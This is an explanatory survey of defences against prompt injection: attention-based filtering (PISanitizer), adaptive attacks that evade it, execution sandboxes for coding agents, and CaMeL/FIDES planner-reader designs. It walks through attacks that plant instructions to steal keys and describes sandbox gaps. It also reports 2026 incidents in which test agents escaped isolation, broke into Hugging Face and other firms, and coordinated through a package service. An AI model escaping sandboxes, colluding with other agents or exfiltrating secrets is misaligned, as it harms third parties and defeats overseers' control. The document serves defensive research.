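The score is the highest layer average, where each layer's average is taken over its heads. For example, if a model has two layers of two heads, and the heads give a token attention weights of 0.002 and 0.004 in the first layer and 0.03 and 0.01 in the second, the layer averages are 0.003 and 0.02, so the score is 0.02. Averaging all four heads would give 0.0115, and in a model with dozens of layers, the uninformative layers would lower the score much more.

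An instruction usually consists of several tokens in a row, so the method smooths the scores along the document and looks for peaks. It groups peaks less than 10 tokens apart, together with the tokens around them. If the highest score in the strongest group exceeds 0.01, the method deletes the whole group. It then runs the helper again on the shortened document, up to five times in all, in case there are more planted instructions, and passes the remaining text to the main model.

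Geng and colleagues tested most of these choices on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several documents. Giving the helper the user's request instead of the instruction to obey lowered the score on clean documents from 59 to 42, because the method deleted text needed for the answer. When the method judged each token separately, it either deleted too much or missed attacks. At a threshold of 0.05, 16% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1% when it grouped the tokens.

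The operator needs access to the helper model's attention weights, but the main model can be closed, like GPT-5. Storing the attention weights between all pairs of tokens can take a lot of memory. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, it raised memory use at 2,048 tokens from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the input's length. PISanitizer needs only the weights from one token, so an efficient implementation can avoid most of this extra memory use.

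### Results on six long tasks

The main tests used 100 examples from each of six datasets. The tasks were answering questions about research papers and encyclopedia articles, summarising government reports and news, completing code, and finding the paragraph that matches a summary. The simple attack combines several known tricks for making a planted instruction more forceful. The optimised attack adds a string of tokens, found by automated search, that makes the model more likely to obey.

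The baselines include two other methods that remove text. PromptArmor uses a language model, here GPT-4o, to find and delete planted instructions. PromptLocate first uses DataSentinel to decide whether a document contains an attack, then classifies many segments to locate it. The table gives averages over the six datasets, calculated from the paper's results. Usefulness combines each task's own measure on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the total time per answer on clean documents.

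| Defence | Usefulness, clean | Usefulness, simple attack | Simple attack succeeds (%) | Optimised attack succeeds (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 21.5 | 74.3 | 94.7 | 9.6 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 43.8 | 35.5 | 23.3 | 96.0 | 14.9 |
| PromptArmor | 49.2 | 27.5 | 56.0 | 91.5 | 10.8 |
| PromptLocate | 26.3 | 26.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 761.2 |
| PISanitizer | 49.2 | 47.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 10.1 |

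PISanitizer stopped nearly all attacks of both kinds. It caused no measurable loss on clean documents, deleting fewer than one token from each on average. PromptLocate was almost as secure, but it nearly halved usefulness because DataSentinel's false alarms led it to delete harmless text. It also took almost 13 minutes per document.

On attacked documents, PISanitizer deleted about 90% of the attack's tokens, and about 80% of the tokens it deleted were part of the attack. Losing a few neighbouring tokens matters little in a summary but more in code, where usefulness fell from 42 to 37 under the simple attack. Geng and colleagues report that cleaning takes 1.8 seconds on average. The total times suggest that it takes about 0.6 seconds for a clean document and two to three for an attacked one, presumably because each deletion triggers another pass.

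The same small helper model also protected larger models. GPT-5 resisted the simple attack on most of the tasks, but on code completion the attack succeeded 68% of the time without PISanitizer and 0% with it.

None of these tests went far beyond 20,000 tokens, and the fixed threshold of 0.01 may not suit much longer documents. Suppose a planted instruction of 20 tokens gets 150 times the ordinary weight per token. In 10,000 tokens of other text, each planted token gets about 0.0115 of the attention, just enough to be deleted. In 100,000 tokens, each gets about 0.0015, so the instruction stays in. An operator would need to lower the threshold as documents grow, then check how much harmless text the method deletes.

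### The attacker's dilemma

Geng and colleagues argue that their method puts an attacker in a dilemma. A planted instruction has to be strong enough for the main model to obey it, but a stronger instruction also gets more attention from the helper, which makes the method more likely to delete it. A weak instruction might escape deletion, but the main model would probably ignore it.

Their first tests of attacks designed against PISanitizer support this. One attack planted three copies of the instruction, others told the helper to ignore its orders or broke up the run of high scores, and two used an automated search to lower the helper's attention. These six attacks succeeded 35% to 82% of the time without a defence, and at most 4% of the time with PISanitizer. The method makes five passes and the first attack planted only three copies, so the test doesn't show what happens when there are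 more instructions than passes.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later test by members of the same team, contradicts the dilemma. It used a language model to rewrite the planted text so that it looked like a plausible part of the document, and to revise it after failed attempts. The rewriter made the text less conspicuous if the defence had removed it, and more forceful if the main model had ignored it. The table shows attack success averaged over 13 datasets, including the six above. SecAlign++ is another model trained to ignore instructions in documents.

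| Attack success (%) | No defence | PISanitizer | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | SecAlign++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 56 | 11 | 50 | 26 | 4 |
| Combined tricks | 72 | 4 | 58 | 12 | 7 |
| Adaptive rewriting | 99 | 86 | 92 | 45 | 21 |
| Usefulness, no attack | 74 | 74 | 74 | 55 | 58 |

The first two rows fit the dilemma, because the more forceful attack works better on an undefended model and worse against PISanitizer. By the same logic, the rewritten attack should be the easiest to remove because it is the strongest, but it got through 86% of the time. Its success rate averaged 80% on the six long tasks and was 100% on both kinds of summary.

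The dilemma's weak point is its assumption that any text the main model obeys will also draw the helper's attention, even though the two models have different tasks. Someone who asks for a summary wants the main model to use whatever the document presents as important. A planted passage that passes for an important notice may therefore shape the summary without drawing the helper's attention as an order would. This could explain the 100% on summaries, though the attack's results alone can't confirm it. A correlation between obedience and attention across ordinary attacks isn't enough for security, because an attacker needs only one exception.

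Attention is also an imperfect measure of influence. Geng and colleagues point out that a token which receives no attention can't affect the output, but their method measures only attention from the output token. Information can also pass from the planted instruction to a later token, and from there to the output. In *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of attacks on automatic grading, the warning that received the most attention was not necessarily the one that best suppressed the attack. This was a small case study on one model, and it concerned warnings rather than planted instructions, but it shows that more attention to a text doesn't always mean more obedience to it.

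The adaptive test gave the attacker many attempts and information about why each had failed. An outsider who plants an instruction in a contract normally gets one attempt and may never learn the result. But PISanitizer's code and its helper model are public, so an attacker could practise against a copy. Keeping the helper and its settings secret would make practice less reliable, though an attack that works on one helper may well work on another.

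SecAlign++ did better in this test, but with a large loss of usefulness. This doesn't show that training is safer in general, since the optimised attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time. *Heads of Security* (2026) cites a near-100% success rate for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a larger Llama model protected by SecAlign, an earlier version of the method. Geng and colleagues suggest combining PISanitizer with a trained model, which could help because the two failed on different attacks, but an attacker could also optimise against the combination.

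These later results come from the developers of PISanitizer, so the failure is more credible, but the successes still lack outside confirmation. Liu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on PISanitizer, did not include it in their benchmark. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) also leaves such methods out of its comparison, arguing that they can require a lot of computation and damage the meaning of the text. On the six long tasks, at least, the added time and the damage to clean documents were small.

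### Legitimate instructions and planted lies

Many documents contain instructions that the user wants the assistant to follow, such as payment instructions in an invoice or configuration steps in a manual. PISanitizer can't distinguish these from an attacker's instructions, because the helper follows both.

The six long tasks hardly test this, since a model rarely needs to follow an instruction in a news story to summarise it, but AgentDojo does. On its tasks without attacks, PISanitizer lowered GPT-4o's usefulness from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 cases where it did damage and found that 11 involved legitimate instructions essential to the task, such as a request to pay a bill into a given account. Telling whether such a request is an attack requires knowing whether the account is genuine.

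When AgentDojo did contain attacks, PISanitizer reduced their success from 48% to 3%, and usefulness rose from 40% to 67% because the hijacked agent had been failing at its real task. In *PIArena*, however, Geng and colleagues found no improvement on WASP, a set of attacks on web agents. There, 37% of attacks succeeded without the defence and 38% with it. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 40% to 7%, but usefulness also fell, from 56% to 43%.

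An attacker can also plant a false statement instead of an instruction. If a user asks which software package to use and a document falsely calls a malicious one the best, the model may recommend it without obeying any instruction in the document. *PIArena* tested such false statements in documents retrieved to answer factual questions. The model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time without a defence, 67% with PISanitizer and 58% with SecAlign++. Attention Tracker reduced this to 1%, but only by blocking so much that no useful answers remained even without an attack.

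A search for instructions therefore can't detect most planted lies. To catch one, a defender needs another source to check the claim against or some reason to distrust the document.

### Tracing an answer back to its source

Tracing methods start from the answer and look for the text that caused it, so they can in principle point to a false statement as well as an instruction. *TracLLM* (2025) calls this context traceback and perturbs parts of the input to measure their effect on a given answer. On a long document this takes many runs of the model, even though the method narrows the search as it goes. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights instead and reports better results than earlier methods.

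Tracing an answer to the text that caused it doesn't show whether that text was malicious, because correct answers can be traced in the same way. A defender who wants to delete the text automatically must first use a detector to decide whether there has been an attack, and the detector can be wrong. When Geng and colleagues combined AttnTrace with the detector DataSentinel on HotpotQA, usefulness on clean documents fell from 59 to 40. With Prompt Guard as the detector, usefulness didn't fall, but 56% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 66% without a defence.

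Tracing is better suited to investigating an attack after it has happened. Once a company knows that its assistant has forwarded an invoice to a stranger, it can use tracing to find the line on page 60 of the contract that caused this, then search other documents for the same line.

Other researchers train a detector on attention instead of using a fixed rule. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a detector that classifies each token as planted or not, combines these results to classify the whole document, and deletes the suspicious tokens. *BASIS* (2026) applies a probe to attention during prefill and tests it against attacks optimised both to hijack the model and to evade the probe. A trained detector could learn patterns that PISanitizer's threshold misses, but Kawasaki and Lee's results suggest that it would need training examples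 from the kinds of documents and tools it will be used with.

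## What does an execution sandbox stop when detection has failed?

Filters, probes, refusals and tools that remove planted text all depend on recognising an attack, and each misses some. When attackers kept rewriting their planted instructions, 86% of attacks got past PISanitizer. An operator whose agent can run programs therefore has to plan for planted instructions that succeed. An execution sandbox is an environment, enforced outside the model, that limits the damage by restricting which files, network addresses and credentials the agent's actions can reach.

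When an agent tries to open a file, the operating system checks only whether the sandbox's rules permit it, not the reason for the request. The length of the input doesn't affect that check, so a rule that blocks a folder works as well after 900,000 tokens as after 200. However, the rules stop only the actions that somebody thought to forbid.

A sandbox does nothing when the harm is the text of the answer. If a user talks a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, he gets what he wanted without the model opening a file or a network connection. Sandboxes mainly help against outsiders who hijack an AI agent, and they help against users only when a user wants the AI agent itself to do the damage, for example by attacking another company's server.

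### The layers

Programs reach files, the network and other programs through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can therefore block programs from opening or changing files outside certain folders. With a system-call filter, it can also reject whole types of request. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes an optional filter on Linux that blocks one kind of connection to other programs on the same machine. One such connection controls Docker, a program for running containers, and access to it in effect gives access to the whole machine.

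A container gives the agent its own files and network settings but shares the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let a program escape. A micro-virtual machine is a small simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. An agent that took over the inner kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

Other layers control what leaves the sandbox. A network allow-list restricts which addresses an agent may contact. An operator can also keep passwords and keys outside the sandbox, in a separate service that adds them to approved requests. The agent may also need a person's approval before certain actions.

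| Layer | What enforces it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| File restrictions | The kernel | Misuse of files that the task needs |
| System-call filter | The kernel | Harmful use of the calls that remain |
| Container | The kernel it shares with the host | A flaw in that kernel |
| Micro-virtual machine | The hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor, or in a service the agent can reach |
| Network allow-list | A proxy or firewall outside the sandbox | Secrets sent to a permitted address |
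| Credentials kept outside | A service that adds them to requests | Harmful requests that the credential permits |
| Human approval | The user | A harmful action that looks routine |

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that introduced Claude Code's sandbox, explains that an agent with open network access could send away any key it can read, and that an agent with unrestricted file access could change the system around it to gain network access.

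### A planted instruction and a secret key

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a 500,000-token repository. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notes of a third-party library for any agent that reads it to send the developer's cloud key to an outside server. No detector catches the instruction, and the model obeys it. Claude Code is a useful example here because Anthropic documents what each of its barriers does and doesn't cover.

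The agent first has to read the key, which is in the developer's home folder, and a rule that blocks that file stops the theft at this step. By default, though, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the developer has to name them. It also covers only shell commands, the text commands that an agent runs to start other programs. Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules, so blocking the key only in the sandbox's file settings doesn't stop that tool from reading it.

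Suppose the agent gets the key and runs a command to send it to the attacker's server. A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested address against the allow-list. The list starts empty, so in the ordinary mode the developer has to approve or refuse the new address. If she approves it, the address stays open for the rest of the session. A stricter setting refuses every unlisted address without asking, so she can't carelessly approve the attacker's.

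The agent could instead try to loosen its own limits. Claude Code's settings are ordinary files, and some are in the project folder, where the agent needs write access. The sandbox therefore blocks changes to those files, even if the developer has allowed writes to the folder that contains them.

The sandbox also allows exceptions by design, because some legitimate programs don't work in it. When a command fails there, Claude may ask to run it again without restrictions. Depending on the mode, the developer or a second model decides whether to allow this, or the command runs with no review. An administrator can switch this retry off.

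Keeping the credential outside the sandbox is a stronger barrier, because the agent then has no credential to steal. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the key. The proxy swaps in the real key only when a request goes to an address where the developer allows its use, so an attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, a feature that Anthropic still labels experimental. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a separate service holds the credentials for git, the system that stores a codebase's history. Before attaching the real credential, Anthropic says, this service runs checks, such as whether the agent is pushing changes only to the configured branch.

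An agent can still misuse a key that it can't read. If the key permits deleting a database at an approved address, the proxy will attach the key to the agent's request to delete it. The operator has to limit what the key can do, for example by issuing a read-only key.

### The channel that the task needs

Many secrets have to be inside the sandbox because the agent works with them. An agent that analyses customer complaints needs the complaints, and one that fixes unreleased software needs the code. If the task also requires the agent to send something out, no barrier described so far can block a message that leaks these secrets while letting the legitimate one through.

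Tallam and Miller (2025) argue in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, for example, an agent acting on a planted instruction can put sensitive data into a plausible message. The operating system is working correctly when it lets the message through, since the rules allow the agent to send mail. Tallam and Miller work for a small security company and did not test this claim, but it follows directly from how an allow-list works.

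For a coding agent, the equivalent of email is often GitHub, where developers share code. If an allow-list includes GitHub's address, the agent can connect to an attacker's pages there as well as the developer's own. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't check what a command is sending. Anthropic warns that allowing such broad addresses can let data leak, and that code inside the sandbox may be able to disguise where it's connecting.

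Limits on the volume of outgoing data don't help much. A 256-bit key is only 64 characters in hexadecimal, so a limit that would catch someone copying a whole database would let the key through. An operator could search outgoing messages for known secrets, but that again relies on detection, and an agent that can run programs can disguise what it sends.

An attack can also get out of the sandbox through the project folder. The agent must be able to edit the code there, so it can add harmful code that the developer may later run outside the sandbox with her full permissions. Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code says that any setup with a writable project folder carries this risk.

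An operator can narrow the permitted channel, for instance by allowing pushes to only one branch or mail to only one recipient. This helps when the operator knows the right destination in advance. When the destination depends on the task, the operator needs a rule that accounts for where the data came from, which an ordinary sandbox doesn't track.

### How developers isolate coding agents

Claude Code could originally read files by default, but it had to ask for approval before most changes and commands. Anthropic found that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. With a sandbox, the agent can run commands freely inside fixed limits and has to ask only when it needs to go beyond them. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

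That figure measures convenience and is only indirect evidence of security. Anthropic doesn't say how many developers or sessions it covers, or whether users examined the remaining questions more carefully. In the same post, the company claimed that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but its current documentation states that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary" and lists the gaps described above.

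The defaults matter too, because many users never change them. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and on Windows the user must first install a Linux environment. If a necessary component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless it has been set to refuse to start. Companies can require the sandbox for all their developers and lock the list of permitted addresses.

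OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with tighter limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default, and on a user's own machine the operating system typically confines the agent to the current project folder. OpenAI says the cloud version runs in OpenAI-managed containers, where a setup phase can use the network to install the software the project needs before the agent starts work. A user can still switch off both the sandbox and the approval questions.

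OpenAI (2026) describes a somewhat looser arrangement for its own staff's use of Codex. The agent can contact expected addresses, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't contact certain others, such as a public text-sharing site. Login credentials are kept in the operating system's protected store. Some common commands, including ones that only display proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval. They can't do much damage themselves, but they can bring an outsider's text into the agent's context. OpenAI reports no measurement comparable to Anthropic's 84%.

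OpenAI also reduces the number of questions by having a second model answer some of them. This reviewer receives the planned action and the recent context, and can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has authorised clearly enough. A model isn't subject to fatigue from repeated questions, but it can misjudge what the user wanted, especially if the context contains planted text. Using a model to approve actions therefore makes that part of the sandbox depend on detection again.

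### How isolation held in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems from test environments meant to be isolated. The agents were trying to complete tasks during training or testing, and nobody had hijacked them with a planted instruction or a long-context attack. The incidents are therefore evidence only about the strength of isolation.

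In the larger one, OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access but could reach an internal service for installing software packages. That service had its own internet connection for downloading them.

According to OpenAI's technical report, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their test sandbox on 9 July. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from connecting directly to the internet. That agent then got out through the package service by exploiting flaws unknown to both OpenAI and the service's developer.

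Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

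The agents also weren't supposed to communicate with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. The agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to leave messages for one another, so, as with permitted email, they used an allowed function for a purpose nobody had intended.

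Communication makes isolation much harder. Suppose each agent has one chance in a thousand of finding a way out of its sandbox (an invented figure), independently of the others. A single agent then almost always stays inside. But with 1,200 agents, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1200}\approx 70\%$$

If the agents can share what they find, the others can follow it out.

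These agents were also unusually persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The more computation OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to take part. An office assistant that has obeyed an instruction in a contract would normally try much less hard to escape, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary sandboxes fail. But other sandboxes share the weak point, because any company that lets sandboxed agents install software has to connect them to this kind of service.

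The incident also shows why several layers may protect less than they appear to. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts, and fail independently, both fail once in 10,000. But if both allow traffic to the same package service, a flaw in that service gets an agent past both.

People missed several warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the test but decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July they found that agents had taken over the package service. They took it offline, fixed the problems they knew about, and let the tests resume on 7 July.

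OpenAI monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't doing so on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic for a new kind of incident, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this one.

OpenAI has since begun requiring high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. It removed the package service from the affected environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services that sandboxes can reach. Staff who receive a severe alert are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The technical report says nobody should assume any single control is fully reliable.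 METR's investigation didn't cover these changes, so the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI.

*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had accessed the real systems of three organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype. They were supposed to attack fictional targets in isolation, but a misconfigured test environment let them reach real ones.

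The isolation was missing from the start in all three incidents, so their rate of about one in 47,000 (3 of 141,006 runs) doesn't measure how often a working sandbox fails. Testing before each run that the environment blocked what it was supposed to block would have helped, whereas a stronger container would not. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives users a simple version of this test, a few commands that should fail if the sandbox is on. OpenAI is building automated tests that use its own models to look for such gaps.

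Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, adds that the company temporarily halted some training and strengthened its security.

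OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and have red-teamers attack them. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, while other work needed further upgrades first.

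## Can text that an agent reads be kept from steering its actions?

A sandbox can't help much when an assistant has to email an address that it finds in a contract, because the sandbox doesn't track where the address came from. Several newer designs deal with this by separating planning from reading. One model decides what to do without receiving the document, another reads the document but can't act, and ordinary code controls what passes between them.

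### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a basic defense that uses two models. A planning model (which Willison calls "privileged") takes the user's request and can call tools, such as email. A reading model ("quarantined") processes untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores the untrusted text and the reading model's answers under names such as VAR1, and gives the planning model only the names.

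If the user wants a summary of her latest email, the planning model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email and store it as VAR1, have the reading model summarise it, store the summary as VAR2, and display VAR2. The planning model never receives the text of the email or the summary. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks text to the planning model removes the protection.

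The pattern protects the choice of actions, but an attacker can still change the values that those actions use. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025 and built CaMeL to close this gap. CaMeL's planning model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks a data-flow policy before each tool call.

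### Sending a file to an address in a contract

Suppose an office worker asks her assistant to send a floor plan to the surveyor named in an 80-page contract. The planning model gets her request and a description of the tools, and writes something like this:

```
contract = read_file("contract.pdf")
address = ask_reader("Find the surveyor's email address", contract, EmailAddress)
drawing = read_file("floor_plan.pdf")
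send_email(recipient=address, attachment=drawing)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and labels the contract untrusted, because outsiders wrote it. On the second line, the reading model searches the contract and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels this address untrusted too, since it came from the contract. The third line loads the floor plan. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the policy. The policy might allow email only to addresses that the user typed or already has in her contacts, and require her approval for any other address.

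Suppose page 60 contains an instruction to forward her recent invoices to an outside address. The reading model may follow it, but it has no tool for sending mail, and no step in the plan fetches invoices. The instruction can at most make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of the surveyor's. Willison's original design would then send the floor plan to the attacker, whereas CaMeL's interpreter stops and asks the user about the address.

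The user would get the same question if the address were genuine, because either address would come from the contract. The labels record only where a value came from, so she has to check the address herself, and she may well approve one that merely looks plausible.

### How labels combine

FIDES, a system from Microsoft that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses the same kind of labels and gives exact rules for combining them. If an agent computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $z$ is trusted only if both $x$ and $y$ are. The people who may read $z$ are those who may read both:

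$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both files.

FIDES combines two basic policies. Under the first, the agent can take an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Under the second, the agent can send $z$ to a group of recipients only if all of them belong to $R_z$. A planted instruction could still make the agent send a message under the second policy, but the message can only reach people who were already allowed to read its contents, which limits the damage.

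### What a longer document changes

The planted instruction never reaches the planning model, whose input is the same whether the contract has 500 tokens or 500,000. A classifier has to find the instruction, which gets harder as the document grows. This conclusion follows from the design, since Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on a standard set of tasks and didn't vary the length of the documents.

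The reading model still has to process the full contract. It may overlook the real address among 50,000 tokens or return a planted one, so a long document may make a false value more likely even though the plan stays the same.

The user also has to keep the document out of her request. If she pastes the contract into the chat, the planning model receives page 60 as part of her instructions. Willison warned about this in 2023, and Tallam and Miller list CaMeL's trust in the user prompt as one of its gaps. Because the design trusts the user, it does nothing against a misuse attack.

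Reading more can also make the labels more restrictive. A summary of ten files can go only to people who are allowed to read all ten. If an agent keeps everything in one context, a single untrusted email makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids much of this by showing the planning model a name in place of a value when the value itself would make the label on the model's context more restrictive.

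### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues ran them with GPT-4o. The table shows the average completion rate across the four settings, calculated from the paper's results, and the number of attacks counted as successful after a manual review.

| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks (%) | Successful attacks |
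|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 84 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, policies | 42 | 0 |
| All tool results hidden, no reading model, no policies | 47 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 61 | 21 |
| FIDES, policies | 50 | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack, but FIDES's task completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, which is an ordinary agent under the same policies. On Slack tasks, those policies cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 93% to 20%, because almost anything it read made its later actions untrusted.

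FIDES also did only slightly better than the agent that hid all tool results, and that agent needed no policies to stop the attacks. A stronger model uses FIDES better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with policies was 16 points instead of 8.

The zeros depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with policies. In their review, Costa and colleagues discounted cases where a policy blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack changed some text without redirecting the agent. They also labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. A real operator has to guess which fields an attacker will use.

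The evidence on CaMeL's own completion rate is weaker. Tallam and Miller (July 2025) report a rate of 67% on AgentDojo but give no undefended baseline or attack figure. They don't say which version of the CaMeL paper they used, though one existed by April and another is dated June, and their reference for the figure leads to a different paper. In a later test with Claude Haiku 4.5, described below, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks, but that test also had no undefended baseline.

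### When the next step depends on the text

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the agent has to know about the text it handles. In 26 tasks, it only has to pass data from one tool to another. In 51, a model has to process the text, for instance to summarise it, but the sequence of actions stays the same. In the remaining 20, the right next step depends on the text.

Someone might ask her assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. CaMeL can handle this if the planning model writes both branches in advance. But it can't handle "do whatever is on the to-do list in this email", because the planning model can't write steps for a list it hasn't read.

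In FIDES, the planning model can either read the hidden text, which makes its context untrusted and restricts what it can do afterwards, or have the reading model answer a question about the text in a fixed format, such as yes or no. In the calendar example, the planning model receives only the answer that the emails contain a meeting request. The reading model then extracts the date and participants, which go to the calendar tool without the planning model seeing them.

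A choice among $k$ options can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight actions at most three. The limit is the same for a short email and a 500,000-token document. An attacker could use a one-bit answer to get a false meeting into the calendar, but couldn't fit an instruction to forward invoices into it. The answer is still untrusted, so an operator has to decide that this small influence is acceptable. The AgentDojo results don't show how well this works in practice, because Costa and colleagues left the fixed formats out of the version they tested.

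The same idea can work across many files. Willison describes a pattern from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) in which an agent finds this month's invoices and sends them to accounting. A separate sub-agent reads each file and returns only whether it's relevant. A planted instruction can get its own file wrongly included or left out, but it can't affect the others. An attacker could still slip a fake invoice into the batch.

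Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these tasks because the file is untrusted.

### Summaries, answers and policies

Geng and colleagues, who developed PISanitizer, argue that defences of this kind are poorly suited to summarising and question answering, and that their policies are hard to specify. FIDES can handle a summarising task by having the reading model write the summary, which the agent then sends without the planning model seeing it. A planted line can't change the recipient, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that it can make the summary empty or wrong. They suggest a stricter policy that requires the message itself to be trusted, which would block a summary of any email from outside.

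So the objection holds for tasks that produce only text. An AI reviewer's only output is its score for a scientific paper, and that score is what an author who hides a line in white type wants to change. A summary can also pass a planted instruction on to the user. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a PDF contains a line asking the reader to forward the file to an outside finance address, and an employee who sees that line in her summary might do so. They propose checking outputs for such instructions, but this again depends on detection. An operator could also clean the document with PISanitizer before the model reads it, but adaptive attacks on summaries got past it every time.

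Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that FIDES's two basic policy rules are enough for most practical scenarios. The rules are short, but somebody still has to label every source and tool correctly. In the passage Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues accept that users have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and that frequent questions may tire them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through himself.

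CaMeL attaches a separate policy function to each tool, which creates a further problem for large companies. Tallam and Miller expect hundreds of these functions to become inconsistent. They suggest managing the rules centrally, in a language designed for access rules, so that tools can share them.

They also argue that CaMeL fails many harmless tasks because it treats all untrusted data as equally risky, so they propose sorting actions by risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, moving a file within the user's own environment might need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need full checks and approval by more than one method. They don't report testing either proposal on CaMeL.

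### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these defences. An undefended agent that completes 84% of tasks is only safe to use if a person approves every action with consequences. An agent with policies has to ask only when it can't show that an action complies. They therefore measure

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

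Suppose an agent gets four tasks. It completes one with no approvals, one with one approval and one with three, and fails the last. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50% and its TCR@3 is 75%. Earlier studies compared the TCR@0 of a protected agent with the completion rate of an unprotected agent that had no limit on approvals.

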